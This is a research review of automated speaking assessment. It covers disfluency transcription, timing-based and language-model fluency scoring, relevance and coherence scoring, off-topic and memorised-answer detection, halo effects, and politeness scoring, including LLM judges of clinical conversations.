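Some systems now transcribe disfluencies much better. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, scored recognisers with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a system misses disfluencies or adds ones the speaker didn't say. In English, a newer AssemblyAI model scored 93 for fillers and 85 for repetitions, while a medium-sized Whisper model scored 14 and 8. But the English recordings came from one person reading conversational scripts aloud, so learners may be harder to transcribe. In German, AssemblyAI's score for fillers fell to 22.

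Developers can also train a recogniser to write down everything, including filled pauses. CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper adapted in this way, accurately transcribed 93% of the filled pauses of thirteen speakers in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026). *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025) tested Whisper on the Speak & Improve recordings of learner speech. After training on transcripts with precisely labelled fillers, Whisper had a word error rate of 5.5%, about 11% lower than after training on the study's "Pure" transcripts.

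Word timestamps can also be wrong. On disfluent speech, Wagner and colleagues found that the word boundaries from an unmodified Whisper were off by 568 milliseconds on average, more than twice the length of the shortest pause researchers usually count. Their method reduced the error to 102 milliseconds. Even if the timestamps for the transcribed words were perfect, an "um" missing from the transcript would look like silence, which listeners seem to mind much more than an "um".

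Software can avoid part of this problem by finding pauses directly in the audio. In the meta-analysis by Suzuki and colleagues, timing measures predicted ratings about equally well whether people or programs marked up the recordings. Giving the audio to a speech language model without further training is a worse solution, because *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech* found that such a model overrated weak speakers.

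### Combining timing with a language model

Uehara tested whether a language model adds anything to timing measures. The recordings were 90-second extracts from role-plays in which a learner and an interviewer talk about part-time jobs. Uehara scored 130 of the archive's 140 speeches, leaving out four by native speakers and six with no available audio. The median learner said 84 words in 54 seconds.

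The interviewer's speech would have distorted the timings, so Uehara used official transcripts of the learners' turns to pick out their words from a timed automatic transcript. A program then calculated five features for each learner, counting silences of at least a quarter of a second as pauses.

| Feature | Expected effect on fluency | Correlation with fluency ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of run | Positive | 0.75 |
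| Pause ratio | Negative | −0.72 |
| Speech rate | Positive | 0.68 |
| Recogniser's confidence in the words | Positive | 0.60 |
| Rate of long pauses | Negative | −0.58 |

Uehara used earlier research to decide in advance whether each feature should raise or lower the score. The program converted each feature to standard deviations above or below the mean, reversed the sign of the two pause features, and averaged all five. It did not use human ratings to choose weights, so the result cannot come from fitting the formula to the raters in the test.

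Separately, DeepSeek-chat, a text model, gave each learner a single fluency score. It received a rubric and the transcript, but no scored examples. Uehara tried three ways of adding pause information. The first gave summary statistics, such as the number of pauses and their average length. The second marked each pause where it occurred, for example "(0.8s)". The third added an instruction to give more weight to pauses in the middle of a clause and before uncommon words.

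| Scorer | Rank correlation with the average human fluency rating |
|---|---|
| Five timing features | 0.764 |
| Language model with pause statistics | 0.774 |
| Language model with each pause marked | 0.705 |
| Language model with marked pauses and extra instructions | 0.687 |
| Timing features blended with the language model | 0.818 |

The blend agreed with the raters' consensus more closely than 81% of the individual raters did. The best rater's agreement with the consensus was 0.88, and the median rater's was 0.73. The timing features alone scored slightly above the median, so a simple calculation ranked these learners about as well as a typical trained rater did.

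Blending the timing features with the language model's scores raised the correlation by 0.054 (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.108). The language model used only about six distinct scores, which left 27% of pairs of learners tied, and the timing features could separate those pairs. When Uehara blended the features with the weakest of the three language-model versions, the correlation was still 0.815. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the timing features, with the language model adding a rough second estimate.

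These correlations measure how well the scorer ranks learners, but the blend does not assign anyone a level on a rubric. Each timing feature is relative to the average of the 130 learners, so the same recording would get a different score in a stronger group. A test would need fixed reference values and a conversion to its own scale, which would probably require human scores.

### Marking pauses in the text

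Marking each pause did not improve the language model's scores, although human listeners do react to where pauses fall. Uehara suggests that the model is poor at the necessary arithmetic. A language model only approximates the total when it adds up silences, which a program can do exactly.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The difference between marked pauses and summary statistics was −0.069, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to +0.08. The extra instructions lowered the correlation slightly in the main analysis but raised it by 0.08 when Uehara used software to separate the speakers. Uehara reports no results without pause information, so the study does not show how much that information helped the model.

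TextPA, a system described in *Read to Hear* (Chen, Ma and Hirschberg, 2025), gives language models a transcript and two strings of phonemes, the individual sounds that software detected in the recording. One string includes the pauses, in the form "D (0.12s pause) G". The models then score accuracy and fluency without any scored examples.

On 2,500 recordings of sentences read aloud, fluency scores based on the transcript alone correlated with human scores at 0.310. Adding phonemes without pauses raised the correlation to 0.458, while adding phonemes with pauses instead raised it to 0.553. The two phoneme transcriptions used different phonetic alphabets, so pauses may not explain the whole difference. Language models probably still benefit from information about pauses, and Uehara's results suggest that summarizing the pauses works about as well as marking each one.

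Chen and colleagues also found that a worse speech recogniser could produce a more useful transcript. When the language model had only the transcript of these sentences, its fluency scores correlated with human scores at 0.431 using the smallest Whisper model and 0.310 using a large one. The small model's errors reflect the speaker's difficulties, which the large model obscures by turning unclear speech into sensible sentences. The small model's advantage disappeared when the language model also received the phonemes and pauses.

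TextPA reached 0.650 for fluency on 50 clips of learners talking freely to a chatbot, almost the same as an audio version of the same language model (0.648). With so few clips, the 95% confidence interval for TextPA's result runs from about 0.45 to 0.79. An acoustic model trained on human scores reached 0.683 on these clips, and averaging its scores with TextPA's gave 0.784. Combining a sound-based measure with a language model's judgment again worked better than using either alone. This is the closest thing to independent support for Uehara's blend, but it is not a replication, because the recordings, models and features were all different.

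A better way to use pause position may be to count mid-clause pauses with ordinary software and add the count as another feature. The open-source *Fluency Annotation System* already detects such pauses, along with repetitions and self-repairs. Lu and Rogers caution that automatic fluency tools perform inconsistently across groups of learners, so a testing programme would have to check the counts on its own test takers.

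### Fluency or general ability

Because Uehara's timing measure correlates well with all ten criteria, it may simply measure general ability in English. Partial correlations offer a way to check. They show how closely two things are related among people who are equal on a third, which here is the raters' overall score for each speech:

> partial correlation = (*r* − *a* × *b*) / √((1 − *a*²) × (1 − *b*²))

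Here *r* is the correlation between the timing measure and a criterion, and *a* and *b* are their respective correlations with the overall score. If *a* is 0.75 and *b* is 0.95, *r* would be 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.71, if timing were related to the criterion only through overall ability. An *r* of 0.77 gives a partial correlation of +0.28, and an *r* of 0.68 gives −0.16. Similar raw correlations can therefore have partial correlations with opposite signs, as in Uehara's results.

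| Criterion | Raw correlation with timing measure | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.77 | +0.44 |
| Accuracy | 0.74 | +0.27 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | −0.04 |
| Logicality | 0.69 | −0.17 |
| Sophistication | 0.68 | −0.30 |

Among learners with the same overall score, those with better timing tended to get higher fluency ratings (+0.44), which is good evidence that the measure captures something specific to fluency. But this is well below the raw agreement of 0.77, so much of that agreement reflects general ability or the raters' general impression.

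The raw correlation is strongly positive, so the −0.30 does not mean that fluent speakers have less sophisticated English. Some negative values are almost inevitable, because the more fluent of two learners with the same overall score is likely to be weaker at something else. A company should not present a timing measure as a score for logic or sophistication, however well the raw correlations support it.

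### How far the result generalises

Uehara's study has a single author and used one collection of recordings and one language model. The learners were all between levels A2 and B2 and came from ten Asian first-language groups, which were too small to show whether the scoring is fair. Uehara works for Aflo Technologies, which hosts the system, and has not released the code.

A live product would also lack official transcripts of what the learner said. When Uehara separated the speakers with software instead, the correlation on 125 recordings fell to about 0.72 for the timing features and 0.78 for the blend. These results are still good, and probably a better guide to what a company could expect.

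Two findings fit poorly with earlier research. Uehara left out articulation rate, arguing that previous work predicted a weak relationship, and found a correlation of only 0.08 with fluency ratings. But Suzuki and colleagues, whom Uehara cites for other measures, had found an average correlation of 0.62. (Uehara also describes their figures as correlations with proficiency, when they are correlations with perceived fluency.) The strong results for pauses and speech rate are also surprising, because the meta-analysis found almost no relationship in dialogues like these. The role-plays may resemble monologues more than the earlier conversations did, or the difference may come from how Uehara isolated the learners' speech. Repeating the experiment on other conversations would help settle this, but nobody appears to have published a replication.

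## Scoring coherence and relevance

A program can measure pauses and speed without any information about the topic, but coherence and relevance depend on meaning. To judge coherence, a rater follows the order of the ideas, the links between them and the references back to earlier points. To judge relevance, the rater compares the answer with what the question asked for. Suppose an interviewer asks two more candidates for the shop job about a time they dealt with a difficult customer. The first replies:

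> "I've wanted to work with phones since I was ten. That year I took my father's phone apart to see how it worked. I couldn't put it back together, so I borrowed a book about repairs. By the time I was twelve I was fixing phones for the whole street, and even difficult customers came back."

The second replies:

> "He thanked me in the end. I called the factory, because the repair was late. A man was shouting at me in the shop. And they gave me a date, the factory, so I passed it on. He'd come in for his phone, that was before."

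The first answer is coherent but off topic, because the candidate never describes dealing with a difficult customer. The second is relevant but poorly organized. It has a problem, a solution and a happy ending, but the ending comes first and the candidate says "he" before the listener knows who that is. A scorer that gives both answers the same middling marks for coherence and relevance is probably measuring the candidates' general English.

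### Comparing the answer with the question

Raina, Gales and Knill (2020) recount in *Complementary Systems for Off-Topic Spoken Response Detection* that the first systems for detecting off-topic speech used vector space models. These typically turn the question and the answer into word counts and measure how similar the counts are. This method would get both candidates wrong, because the first answer repeats "time", "difficult" and "customer" from the question, while the second contains none of them.

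Later systems used word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings, so "shouting" could count as evidence of a difficult customer. One design that Raina and colleagues tested makes a grid with a column for each content word in the question and a row for each content word in the answer. Each cell records how far apart the two words are in meaning. A neural network designed for images then processes the grid and estimates the probability that the answer is relevant.

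A relevance score also has to distinguish a full answer from a partial one. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked on this in *Advancing Automated Speaking Assessment Leveraging Multifaceted Relevance and Grammar Information*, using recordings from an English test in Taiwan in which people answer several questions about a picture. Their system transcribes each recording, and a small language model sorts the words by the question they answer. Other programs then measure how close each piece is in meaning to the matching piece of a sample answer, and how well it fits the picture.

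Sorting the words first raised the share of exactly correct relevance scores from 52.5% to 67.5%. Every accuracy figure in this experiment is a multiple of 1/40, so the test set probably had about 40 answers, which would make the gain six answers. Better evidence comes from a larger test on about 300 answers to questions that were not in the training data. In that test, the full system predicted 71.7% of overall scores exactly, compared with 63.0% without the relevance measures. Scoring against a sample answer can penalise originality. For example, if the candidate in the sample calls the factory, someone who calmed the customer with a joke may lose marks.

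A language model can take the question and the answer in one prompt and needs no sample answer. There is little evidence that it scores spoken answers well for relevance. In the mock-interview study, GPT-4 Turbo and the managers ranked only about 60% of candidate pairs in the same order, though newer models may do better.

### Off-topic answers

Raina and colleagues point out that scoring software is especially vulnerable to off-topic answers because it gives more weight to fluency, pronunciation and language use than to relevance. A candidate could recite a polished speech on the wrong subject and still score well.

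*Gated Convolutional Bidirectional Attention-based Model for Off-topic Spoken Response Detection* (Zha, Li and Lin, 2020) describes a detector of off-topic answers for an app that prepares people for the IELTS speaking test. The researchers trained it on 1.12 million transcribed answers to 1,356 questions. Real off-topic answers are rare (1.3% of about 5,000 answers from the app's paid service), so they made more by pairing answers with the wrong question.

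They set the detector to flag no more than 0.1% of on-topic answers. At that setting, the best version caught 88.2% of off-topic answers to questions in its training data and 69.1% of those to new questions. Out of 10,000 answers, of which 130 are off topic, that would mean roughly:

| Question | Off-topic answers caught | Off-topic answers missed | On-topic answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 115 | 15 | 10 |
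| New | 90 | 40 | 10 |

The limit on false alarms has to be strict because off-topic answers are rare. A detector that flagged 2% of on-topic answers would flag 197 of them here, so most of its flags would be wrong even if it caught all 130 off-topic answers. If half the answers in the test set were off topic, about 98% of the same detector's flags would be right.

Raina and colleagues used a balanced set like this, made from answers to Cambridge's Linguaskill test, so their results look better than they would in practice. They report F0.5, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are off-topic) with recall (the share of off-topic answers caught) and gives precision more weight. F0.5 was above 0.9 for questions in the training data and 0.814 for new questions, which required combining two detectors.

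The results for new questions are probably optimistic in both studies. Zha and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each question, which requires some on-topic answers to that question, and a test has none when the question is first introduced. Both groups also relied on mismatched pairs of questions and answers. In one of Zha and colleagues' examples, someone answers a question about flowers by talking about playing chess with friends. The candidate who talks about repairing phones instead of a difficult customer is much closer to the topic, and so is probably harder to detect.

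In a practice app, a false alarm annoys a learner and a missed answer earns someone undeserved praise. In an admissions test, an honest applicant could lose a university place over a false alarm if the software gave an automatic zero. If a person reviews flagged answers instead, false alarms do much less harm, so the testing company can use a looser cut-off that catches more of the answers that should be flagged.

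According to Pearson's *Score Guide*, a person reviews the content of every answer to certain PTE Academic tasks, such as Describe Image and Retell Lecture, before the scores are final, whether or not the answer was flagged. These reviewers use the same rating scales as the software and see only the response, according to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*. Pearson also calls content a "gatekeeper", so a fluent but irrelevant answer should not earn points for fluency.

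### Memorised answers

A memorised answer can be coherent and on topic, so it can't be reliably detected from either score. Wang, Evanini and colleagues (2019), in *Application of an Automatic Plagiarism Detection System in a Large-scale Assessment*, looked for such answers in a large English test, apparently TOEFL. One test taker, asked about a childhood activity with family, described a French beach using the phrase "how romantic it can ever be", which came from a prepared text about a favourite place.

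Their detector compares each transcript with 224 source texts that human raters had found. It counts shared sequences of one to eleven words and measures similarity of meaning. It also uses SpeechRater to check whether the person sounded more proficient than in four other answers. Those answers were hard to prepare in advance because they discussed material supplied during the test. This second check can catch copying from texts that nobody has found yet. The relaunched TOEFL has no tasks like those four, so ETS would now need another sample of spontaneous speech for the comparison.

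On 1,557 copied answers and 66,400 others, the best detector reached an F1 of 0.761. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so if the two were similar, about a quarter of the flagged answers were not copied and about a quarter of the copied answers were missed. On all the answers from one real test session, recall was 0.897. True recall is probably lower, because an answer counted as copied only if a rater suspected it and an expert confirmed it, and even trained raters often find copying hard to recognise. A confirmed answer scores 0, which is a good reason to keep the expert check. Wang, Evanini and colleagues (2022) later patented a method that compares the transcript with source texts using a similarity grid (*Detection of Plagiarized Spoken Responses Using Machine Learning*).

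Templates are a less clear-cut case, because many honest candidates learn a few stock openings. TOEFL Resources' *more on templates and human raters* quotes Pearson's description of its template detector, which measures an answer's similarity to known templates, amount of authentic content, density of template material and coherence. Pearson passes the results to human raters.

### Measuring coherence

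Off-topic detectors are little help in scoring coherence, because a candidate's words can be just as relevant in any order. A coherence scorer needs information about how statements relate to each other, for example whether one gives the cause of another or contrasts with it. *Automated Speaking Assessment of Conversation Tests with Novel Graph-based Modeling* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) represents these relations as a graph that connects a speaker's responses across a conversation. The graph improved predictions of overall proficiency on a public set of learner interviews, but this does not show that the system could score coherence separately.

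*Towards Modelling Coherence in Spoken Discourse* (2021) has the same weakness. One of its tests takes two answers to the same question by learners from the Philippines, and a coherence model passes if it gives the higher score to the answer with the higher overall grade. A program that measured only vocabulary could do well on this test.

A language model can apply a written definition of coherence directly, but the direct evidence on spoken answers is discouraging. In the mock interviews, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the managers less on coherence than on any other criterion.

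Results for essays are much better. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) tested three language models zero-shot on 140 essays from the ICNALE archive, which also holds the speeches that Uehara scored. On logicality, the models' scores had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 with a reference based on 12 consistent raters, compared with 0.72 for a single rater's scores. But essays contain no false starts or speech recognition errors, so speech may be harder to score.

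### A warning from French clinical dialogues

A high correlation on coherence can mean very little, as *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The researchers were developing a virtual patient for medical students to practise with. They used GPT-4o-mini to rate transcribed and computer-generated dialogues for naturalness, fluency and coherence, all in one call. To check the ratings, they had six people without medical training rate four dialogues each, which gave two human ratings for each of 12 dialogues.

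The model's coherence scores correlated at 0.76 with the average human rating. But the intraclass correlation, which measures how well the human raters agreed with each other, was −0.040. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that two ratings of the same dialogue are no more alike than ratings of different dialogues. If that figure is right, the average ratings are almost entirely noise, so even a perfect scorer could not predict them.

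Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 12 dialogues. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.76 runs from about 0.33 to 0.93, and the true agreement between raters could be as high as 0.5. The rank correlation was only 0.45, so one or two unusual dialogues may have produced much of the 0.76. The mixture of dialogues is also a problem because GPT-4o-mini gave the generated ones higher coherence scores on average, and Bonzi and colleagues warn that such a model may favour the style of generated text. Even a reliable result would have been about the quality of whole dialogues rather than a candidate's speaking skill.

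GPT-4o-mini agreed more closely with human evaluators on yes-or-no items, such as whether the student asked about allergies. The intraclass correlation for checklist scores was 0.41 across 67 recorded dialogues, but 0.85 in scenarios where the student only had to talk to a patient, with no documents to interpret. Instead of requesting a relevance score from 0 to 5, interview designers could have the model check whether the answer describes a difficult customer, what the candidate did and how the situation ended, three checks that the candidate who repaired phones would fail.

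### Testing for a halo effect

Even a reliable correlation with human coherence scores does not prove that a program measures coherence. In a halo effect, a rater's overall impression influences the scores on separate criteria, so a listener who likes a candidate's English also gives a higher score for logic. Some of the overlap between scores is real, since people who know more English usually find it easier to connect their ideas.

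Partial correlation, which Uehara used to check the timing measure, is also a simple way to check coherence scores. If a program's coherence scores are unrelated to human coherence scores among speakers with the same overall score, the program is probably measuring only proficiency. Researchers can run the same check with grammar scores or answer length in place of the overall score.

In another check on their essays, Bannò, Knill and Gales prompted each model for an overall score and compared it with the human reference for logicality.

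| Scorer | Correlation with logicality when scoring logicality | Correlation with logicality when scoring overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 0.723 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.810 | 0.921 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.769 | 0.764 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.824 | 0.771 |

GPT-4.1 predicted logicality much better when the prompt did not mention logicality, and individual human raters showed the same pattern more weakly. The reference logicality scores are barely distinguishable from the reference overall scores, with a correlation of 0.982. The human raters had to give the overall score first, which may have influenced their logicality scores (a halo effect).

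The researchers therefore looked for strengths and weaknesses within each writer's own results. They put the ten criteria on a common scale, averaged them for each writer, and counted a criterion as a weakness if it was unusually far below that writer's average. A scorer that gives a writer the same score on every criterion cannot pass this test. On a version of F0.5 that runs from 0 to 100, flagging every essay would score about 12. GPT-4.1 scored 45 at finding weaknesses in logicality, and a single human rater scored 24. For strengths, GPT-4.1 scored 21 and the human 33. GPT-4.1 seems to detect something specific to logic, but mainly when the logic is poor.

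*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo from scoring errors, again only on essays. A statistical model predicts each score from the essay's quality, the scorer's severity and the criterion's difficulty. If a scorer's errors, meaning the differences between the actual and predicted scores, tend to go in the same direction on different criteria, that suggests a halo. For six cheaper language models, the median correlation between these errors was 0.31 when one call covered all the criteria and 0.16 when each criterion had its own call.

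Separate calls are easy to try, but part of the drop may occur only because the scores no longer share the same random variation. Separate prompts also did not generally improve accuracy in the mock interviews.

Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that language models show more halo than trained humans. On the first of two sets of English essays, the models' median halo was 0.19, while the human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.47. On the second, the models' median was 0.37 and the human raters ranged from 0.53 to 0.59. But when the statistical model included only the humans, their halo fell to between 0 and 0.26, so halo figures from different studies are not comparable.

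For spoken answers, a more direct test would be to change one thing and see which scores change. Putting the second candidate's sentences in order should raise the coherence score without affecting relevance or vocabulary. Pairing the first candidate's answer with "Why do you want to work with phones?" should raise relevance but not coherence. Researchers on off-topic detection already have thousands of answers paired with the wrong question, which could provide much of the material for these tests. If all the scores rise or fall together, the program should report one score instead of several.

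## Scoring politeness and tone

Politeness is how well people's words suit the listener and what they are trying to achieve. "Cover for me on Saturday" is a normal request to a friend who works in the same shop, but a new employee who said it to the manager would sound abrupt. An automated scorer therefore cannot score politeness from the sentence alone.

### Distance, power and imposition

The best-known account of politeness comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. In their view, requests, criticism and refusals threaten the listener's "face", which is roughly the wish for approval and for freedom from interference. The greater the threat, the more a speaker needs to soften the words. Trotzke, Balla and colleagues (2025), in *Asking for help*, present their formula for the size of the threat:

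> weight = social distance + the listener's power over the speaker + size of the imposition

Suppose each part of the formula is scored from 1 to 5. The request to the friend might have a distance of 1, a power of 1 and an imposition of 3, which gives a weight of 5. The request to the manager might have values of 3, 5 and 3, which gives a weight of 11. These numbers are invented, and researchers do not agree on how to tell close relationships from distant ones, so the formula is more useful to rubric writers as a checklist than as a calculation.

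Brown and Levinson also classified the ways people make a request or give an opinion. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) uses Brown and Levinson's four categories, shown here with invented examples.

| Strategy | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on-record | Speaks directly, without softening | "Cover for me on Saturday." |
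| Positive politeness | Builds rapport | "You're brilliant with the weekend crowd. Cover for me on Saturday?" |
| Negative politeness | Reduces the imposition | "Sorry to ask, but could you possibly cover for me on Saturday?" |
| Off-record | Hints, and can deny it later | "I don't know how I'll get to my sister's wedding on Saturday." |

Trotzke and colleagues tested how the wording of a request relates to social distance. Their 330 participants, who spoke English or German, read a request from a young man who needed help with his suitcases at a station, then chose whether he was talking to his brother, a coworker or a stranger. "Help me with this!" suggested someone close to him. Adding "please", or asking a question such as "Can you help me with this?", suggested someone more distant.

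However, people who rate politeness directly may pay little attention to the relationship between speaker and listener. In *Politeness in Requests*, Ragozzino and Domaneschi had 60 Italian speakers rate requests that a laboratory worker made to an intern or to the director. Changing "Bring me the test tube" to "Could you bring me the test tube?" raised ratings by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale, while changing the listener shifted them by less than 0.3. The gap between the two wordings was also no larger for the director than for the intern. The question was "How polite is this sentence?", which may have drawn attention to the sentence. A rubric should probably include a question about whether the wording suits the listener.

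The main objection to Brown and Levinson's account is that politeness norms differ between cultures. *Perception of prosodic and aspectual cues to politeness in teacher directives* cites research in which Russian requests combined directness and politeness differently from requests in some Germanic and Romance languages. A speaker who carries one language's habits into another can therefore sound rude without meaning to. Norms differ slightly even within English. In the suitcase experiment, Americans tended to match "You can help me with this" with a more distant listener, and British participants with a closer one.

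The formula can account for some of this, because the size of an imposition already depends on the culture. But a rubric still has to specify whose norms count. A test of English for nurses in Britain can reasonably use the norms of British hospitals. An employer whose staff and customers come from twenty countries has no obvious standard. Without instructions about which norms to use, a model will apply whatever norms it learned in training.

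### Wording and tone of voice

A transcript preserves apologies, titles, hedges such as "maybe", and the choice between an order and a question, but it loses pitch, loudness and sighs. "Could you wait a moment?" can be considerate or openly hostile, depending on the speaker's tone of voice.

Vergis and Pell (2019), in *Factors in the perception of speaker politeness*, first had people rate the politeness of written requests, then had listeners rate recordings of requests spoken in a polite or rude voice. Both wording and voice affected the ratings, but the effect of voice was much more robust, and a rude voice sometimes cancelled out the advantage of more polite wording. Speakers who are asked to sound rude may exaggerate, so the effect of voice could be smaller in real conversations.

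Human examiners can score politeness and tone separately. In *Comparing holistic and analytic marking methods in assessing speech act production* (2023), four raters scored spoken requests and refusals by 70 American learners of Chinese, using a rubric with separate dimensions for prosody and appropriateness. A program that receives only a transcript would have to leave prosody unscored or guess it from the words.

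A speech language model may judge tone poorly even when it is given the recording. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) used language models to judge spoken conversations with AI systems. When the judges received raw audio, their scores for non-verbal cues barely correlated with people's scores. When the cues appeared as notes in the transcript, such as "[laughs]", the correlation often exceeded 0.85. A scoring system could therefore add notes on tone to its transcripts, but something must first recognise the tone correctly, and recognising that a sentence is sarcastic, for example, is already most of what a politeness scorer has to do.

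Software can also measure tone with features that are easy to compute. *Advancing Politeness and Assertive Communication Through Tone of Voice*, a study of medical and nursing students, treats higher and more varied pitch as a sign of politeness and greater loudness as a sign of assertiveness. But an anxious or angry person may also speak at a higher pitch. Pitch habits also vary between languages, so a scorer that relied on pitch could penalise people for their accent or dialect.

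Nobody appears to have published the most useful experiment, in which a model scores the same candidates for politeness from transcripts and from recordings, and researchers compare both sets of scores with listeners' ratings.

### Scoring second-language pragmatics

Pragmatics is the use of language in context, including the choice of words that suit the situation. Researchers often test it by describing a situation, such as asking a professor for more time, and having the learner respond aloud as they would in real life.

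Youn (2025), in *AI-based L2 Pragmatic Speaking Assessment*, compared ChatGPT-5 with five trained raters on spoken answers from 50 learners of English. The two sets of scores correlated only moderately. ChatGPT was more consistent than the human raters but distinguished less between learners' ability levels. It tended to focus on explicit features, such as set phrases and whether the learner had met the task's conditions. It was inconsistent on answers that strayed from the task and on the implicit social aspects of politeness. Youn sees potential for low-stakes classroom use, which seems reasonable given that ChatGPT handles obvious cases best.

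In *T-FIX* (2025), experts reviewed a language model's judgments about which features of a remark signal politeness. They agreed with it on "please" and "thank you", but found that it often overrated hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". It also took "we" as a sign of solidarity when the speaker meant an institution. In the Speak & Improve experiment by Bannò and colleagues, the order of the descriptors affected the model's judgments most when it scored sociolinguistic appropriateness.

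A model could also reward length rather than politeness. Kishore (2026) points out in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that polite requests are often longer, because reasons and apologies add words. Such a model could therefore still agree well with human raters. Kishore recommends testing for this, and for a preference for formulaic politeness markers. A learner who discovered such a preference could raise their score by adding "please" and "would you mind" to every answer.

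Fine-tuning may help. *Task-Adapted AI Training for L2 Pragmatics Assessment* (2026) trained a small version of Qwen to score requests in Chinese. The data came from 62 American learners who each responded aloud to 20 situations, giving 1,240 answers. Three people rated the transcribed answers for appropriateness. The researchers trained the model on the 489 answers that all three raters scored identically and tested it on the other 751, where its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.65.

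That figure is hard to interpret. The test set contained only answers the raters had disagreed on, so even a perfect scorer would have had trouble predicting their ratings. But the training and test answers apparently came from the same learners and situations, which would make the task easier than scoring a new person in a new situation.

Scores also depend on who the human raters are. In *Rater Effects in Assessing Oral Production of L2 Chinese Pragmatic Performance*, Feng (2026) had 72 native speakers of Chinese score recordings of American learners. Teachers based in China were significantly more severe than those based in the United States, and new teachers were more severe than experienced ones. Teachers in the United States may be more used to American learners' habits. A model trained on one group's scores would probably learn that group's severity.

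### Models as speakers and as judges

Zhao and Hawkins studied how language models produce polite speech rather than how they score it. In their scenarios, one person asks another for an opinion on a performance, such as a presentation or a concert. The person answering has a true opinion of 0 to 3 hearts and may want to be accurate, kind or both.

In one experiment, models chose from eight replies, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". The larger models mostly followed human preferences, but they sometimes chose softened replies when the goal was accuracy. In another, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote their own replies. The models hedged more and were less direct than people, even when giving praise. Human evaluators still preferred the models' replies in 66% of comparisons.

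The study does not show that these habits affect scoring, but if they do, models might overrate a candidate who hedges and underrate one who is warm and direct. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) found that many models are much better at judging whether language is appropriate than at producing appropriate language, and that the two abilities are only weakly related. A company should test its judge directly, for example by replacing the hedges in an answer with equally suitable friendly remarks and checking whether the score falls.

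*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tests a model as a judge more directly, although the model only had to name the politeness strategy in each remark. The model matched the researchers' labels on 91% of 43 remarks, but both researchers had already agreed on all of these. On 135 replies from Zhao and Hawkins's study, it matched 70% of the labels. It identified all 31 bald on-record replies but only 1 of 14 off-record ones.

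The people who checked the labels had information that the judge lacked. For example, they knew that a speaker who said "It was interesting" had privately given the performance 0 out of 3 hearts. Without that knowledge, a human judge might also have missed the hint. Zhao and Hawkins also had language models produce the labels and people correct them, so the 70% doesn't quite measure agreement with independent human raters.

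### A clinical communication study

The most detailed recent evidence on a related skill comes from medical training. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), Hasan, Epstein and colleagues tested whether language models could score conversations between clinicians and patients on three dimensions, each made up of several rated statements.

| Dimension | Statements | Example of what raters look for |
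|---|---|---|
| Empower | 7 | Asks permission before sharing the prognosis |
| Be Explicit | 6 | Says that the cancer has spread, without euphemism or jargon |
| Empathize | 5 | Uses silence appropriately when the patient is upset |

These dimensions cover more than politeness. Asking permission reduces an imposition, and acknowledging a patient's feelings builds rapport. But softening that often counts as polite elsewhere lowers the Be Explicit score, since a patient who hears only gentle hints may not realise that they are dying.

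The human ratings came from an earlier trial by the same University of Rochester group, reported in *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2025). In that trial, 51 health students and professionals each had two video conversations with an actor playing a patient with advanced cancer. The 13 actors rated their own conversations. Four other raters watched the videos without knowing which training the participant had received or whether the conversation came before or after it.

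Hasan and colleagues transcribed the recordings automatically and gave six OpenAI models the transcripts, the rubric and the human raters' instructions. They tried four of the models at two reasoning settings, which made ten candidate judges. The table shows four of these judges and how their scores correlate with the average human rating. The last column is the average size of the error on a scale from 0 to 1.

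| Judge | Empower | Be Explicit | Empathize | Overall | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 0.799 | 0.426 | 0.670 | 0.759 | 0.106 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.777 | 0.598 | 0.697 | 0.774 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.746 | 0.484 | 0.698 | 0.773 | 0.129 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 0.665 | 0.471 | 0.509 | 0.641 | 0.140 |

They chose GPT-5.4 with low reasoning, mainly for its low error. GPT-4.1 would have been at least as good a choice, because its overall error was only 0.002 larger and it did much better on Be Explicit.

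The researchers then compared GPT-5.4 with the human raters. They treated the 13 actors as one source and compared each human source with the average of the other four. The table reports intraclass correlations, which, unlike ordinary correlations, also fall if a rater is too generous or too severe.

| Rater | Correlation with consensus | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.759 | 0.746 |
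| Actors | 0.680 | 0.633 |
| Video rater 1 | 0.806 | 0.780 |
| Video rater 2 | 0.625 | 0.596 |
| Video rater 3 | 0.825 | 0.744 |
| Video rater 4 | 0.642 | 0.638 |

GPT-5.4 did better than three of the five human sources on both measures. It had a slight advantage because it was compared with the consensus of all five sources, while each human source was compared with the consensus of the other four. Against the four video raters alone, its correlation was 0.719 and its intraclass correlation 0.702, both still higher than the actors' results against the same raters. Haut and colleagues report a reliability of 0.882 for the video raters. If this describes their average score, another rater of the same quality should correlate with that average at about 0.76, so GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as one more trained rater.

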